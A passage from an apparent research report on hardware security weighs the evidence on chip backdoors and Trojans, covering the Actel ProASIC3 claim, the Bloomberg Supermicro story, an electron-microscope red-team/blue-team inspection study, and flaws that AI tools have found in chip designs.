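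Calling this a hardware flaw is a little misleading. The network processor is supposed to have access to memory, which becomes dangerous when an attacker takes over the processor and nothing else limits what it can reach. The closest contest problem is a block that accepts requests from a source without the right privileges. A contest team can find that flaw by examining the design, but whether a server is open to Eclypsium's attack depends largely on how its operator configured it.

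### The Actel backdoor

Claims of deliberate sabotage are harder to judge because they involve intent. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported a backdoor in the American company Actel's ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuit the customer configures after manufacture. They found the backdoor among extra functions of the JTAG debug port and concluded that it was in the silicon itself, not in software loaded onto the chip.

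They also extracted the key. According to a passage quoted in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012), someone with this key can disable or reprogram the chip, even if its owner has locked it with their own key. The same passage describes the chip as common in weapons, nuclear power plants and public transport.

A draft leaked by accident in May 2012, and many blogs took it to mean that a Chinese factory had planted the backdoor. Skorobogatov wrote on a University of Cambridge project page, *Research project*, that the two had never claimed this, in their papers or elsewhere.

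On 31 May, Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied having designed any feature to bypass customers' security. It said the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory testing, which it disabled in every chip it shipped, and that they hadn't given it enough detail to check their claim. Skorobogatov lists a reply to Microsemi in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. He and Woods presented the paper at a leading workshop on cryptographic hardware that September.

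The paper is good evidence that the chip had undocumented functions and that a skilled outsider could extract a key to them, but much weaker evidence of sabotage. Manufacturers need special access to test their chips, and an engineer who left that access in place with poor protection would produce much the same result as a saboteur. The word "backdoor" covers both cases. The researchers also had an interest in a dramatic finding because they used their own patented technique. A poster about the work, *Silicon scanning reveals hidden*, calls it the first documented case, to the researchers' knowledge, of a backdoor found in a real chip.

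The original engineer's intent may not matter much to a customer, because an attacker with the key can reprogram the chip either way. In HACK@DAC, a debug function with a weak lock would count as a flaw regardless of intent.

### The Supermicro report

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server motherboards made by the American company Supermicro. According to the allegation, as summarised in CRN's *Read*, the chips were meant to steal sensitive data and ended up in servers at companies including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources. According to a passage quoted by DataCenterNews Asia Pacific, 17 people, including US officials and people inside Apple and Amazon, confirmed the manipulation of Supermicro's hardware or other parts of the attacks.

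All three companies denied it. Supermicro (2018) said the same day that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had told it of one. By late October, all three had called on Bloomberg to retract the story. *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018) noted that nobody had been able to corroborate it. Senior US officials also rejected or questioned the report. Supermicro later quoted the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, as having seen "no evidence" of manipulation.

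In December 2018, the investigations firm Nardello & Co. reported that it had found no malicious hardware. According to MacRumors (2018), the firm tested samples of motherboards in current production and of versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and examined software and design files. Supermicro hired the firm, which is a reason for some caution. Sampling is also a weak way to rule out a targeted attack. If one board in 1,000 had an implant, a random sample of 100 would contain no implants about 90% of the time. Checking the design files helps only if the saboteur changed the design rather than just adding a part at the factory.

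Bloomberg stood by the story in a new article in February 2021, but AppleInsider's *SuperMicro server spy chip story returns, with no more proof than before* (2021) found nothing in that article that corroborated the original.

Flat, detailed denials from several large companies would be unusual if Bloomberg's story were true, since a false denial could expose them to lawsuits from their investors. The denials don't prove that nothing happened, because companies and governments sometimes have reasons to keep a breach secret. Physical evidence could settle the question, because someone could remove an implant from a board, photograph it and let other laboratories examine it. Neither of Bloomberg's articles came with such a specimen, so its reporting is a poor basis for estimating how common hardware sabotage is.

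Even if the report were accurate, an extra chip on a circuit board would not be a hardware Trojan in the contests' sense. Tools that look for Trojans in RTL or a netlist could not have found it.

### Comparing chips with their design files

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting changes themselves. Endres Puschner and colleagues did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), using four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Making new chips with Trojans would have been expensive, so the red team altered the existing layout files of the finished chips instead, creating small differences between the files and the chips.

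The blue team then had to find the differences without knowing where they were. They stripped the chips down to the lowest layers and took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software compared each standard cell in the pictures with the cell at the same place in the layout file. The method found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change on the three older chips. The three it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, where the cells are smallest and a speck of dust can hide several of them.

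The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one for every 3,000. A clean chip with hundreds of thousands of cells would almost certainly trigger at least one alarm, so this rate can't be compared with a false alarm rate for whole designs. But an inspector can check each alarm by looking at the picture to see whether the cell is wrong or just dirty, which is much quicker than working out whether a suspicious piece of RTL has an innocent purpose.

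At the same rate, a larger chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, which would take one person nearly three working years to check at a minute each. Better microscopes and cleaner samples would presumably reduce the number, but the smaller cells of current chips would make the comparison harder.

If a saboteur changed the masks, inspectors need to strip only one good sample, because every chip made from those masks has the same Trojan. If the saboteur instead swapped a few chips during shipping, inspectors face the same sampling problem that Nardello & Co. had with motherboards.

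The method also relies on a trustworthy layout file, so, like equivalence checking, it would miss a Trojan that was already in the RTL. It can find only changes visible in the layers photographed. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) had already described Trojans that alter the impurities in a transistor's silicon without changing the shapes of the metal and other layers.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, which cites the study by Puschner and colleagues, examines how vulnerable standard cell libraries are to Trojans. If two cells in a library do different jobs but look the same in images of the chip, inspection software can't detect when someone has swapped them. A chip company could reduce this risk by avoiding such pairs.

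Andrew "bunnie" Huang's *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) proposes a way to inspect a chip without destroying it, by photographing it through its back with infrared light, which passes through silicon. The pictures are too coarse to show individual gates on a modern chip, so the method is better suited to finding large additions than a single swapped cell.

### What AI has found

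The five flaws Mjolnir reported in OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip are the best-documented AI discoveries in a serious chip design. They are stronger evidence than a contest result because nobody had planted the flaws or knew about them in advance. The demonstrations ran in simulation, so they don't show how much an attacker could do with the flaws on a finished chip.

Hasan and colleagues found that Nvidia's open NVDLA design lacks a privilege check, but this is a weaker example of a security flaw because another block may do the checking.

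It is unclear whether AI has found a security flaw in a commercial chip whose design is secret. Chip companies may well have found some this way, since most participants in Siemens EDA's survey already used AI in verification, and some of the bugs it helped to find were probably security flaws. This would be harder for an outside researcher, because a system like MARVEL or Mjolnir needs to read the chip's RTL code, which the manufacturer doesn't publish.

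An AI agent could still experiment on a finished product by running programs on it and measuring the results, which is how the GPUThor team worked out undocumented behaviour of Nvidia's GPUs. Neither HACK@DAC nor SecRTL-Bench tests this skill, although for closed chips it may be more useful than reading RTL.

### Flaws that leave no record

Even after someone triggers a Trojan, the harm may look like an ordinary breakdown or a leaked password. The lack of a confirmed public case could therefore mean either that sabotage is rare or that saboteurs hide it well. An intelligence agency that found a Trojan might also keep quiet to avoid warning whoever planted it.

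Sabotage may be rare, because a saboteur needs access to the design or the factory, has to wait months for the chips, and risks leaving evidence in every chip. An attacker who can take control of a computer through an accidental flaw such as Rowhammer also has less need to bribe an engineer. But this argument applies less well to a government that wants reliable access to a particular target and is willing to wait.

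The public record of accidental flaws is also incomplete. Researchers study hardware they can buy or rent, so a popular graphics card gets far more attention than a chip in a power station. Companies rarely publish the flaws they fix before manufacture, because they have little to gain and might reveal details of their designs. RTL-checking tools are supposed to catch these flaws, so the better a tool works, the less evidence of its work appears in finished chips.

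A company could publish part of this evidence without describing any individual flaw. For each finished project, it could report how many security flaws its engineers found before manufacture, which method found each one first, and how many more were found after the chip went on sale.
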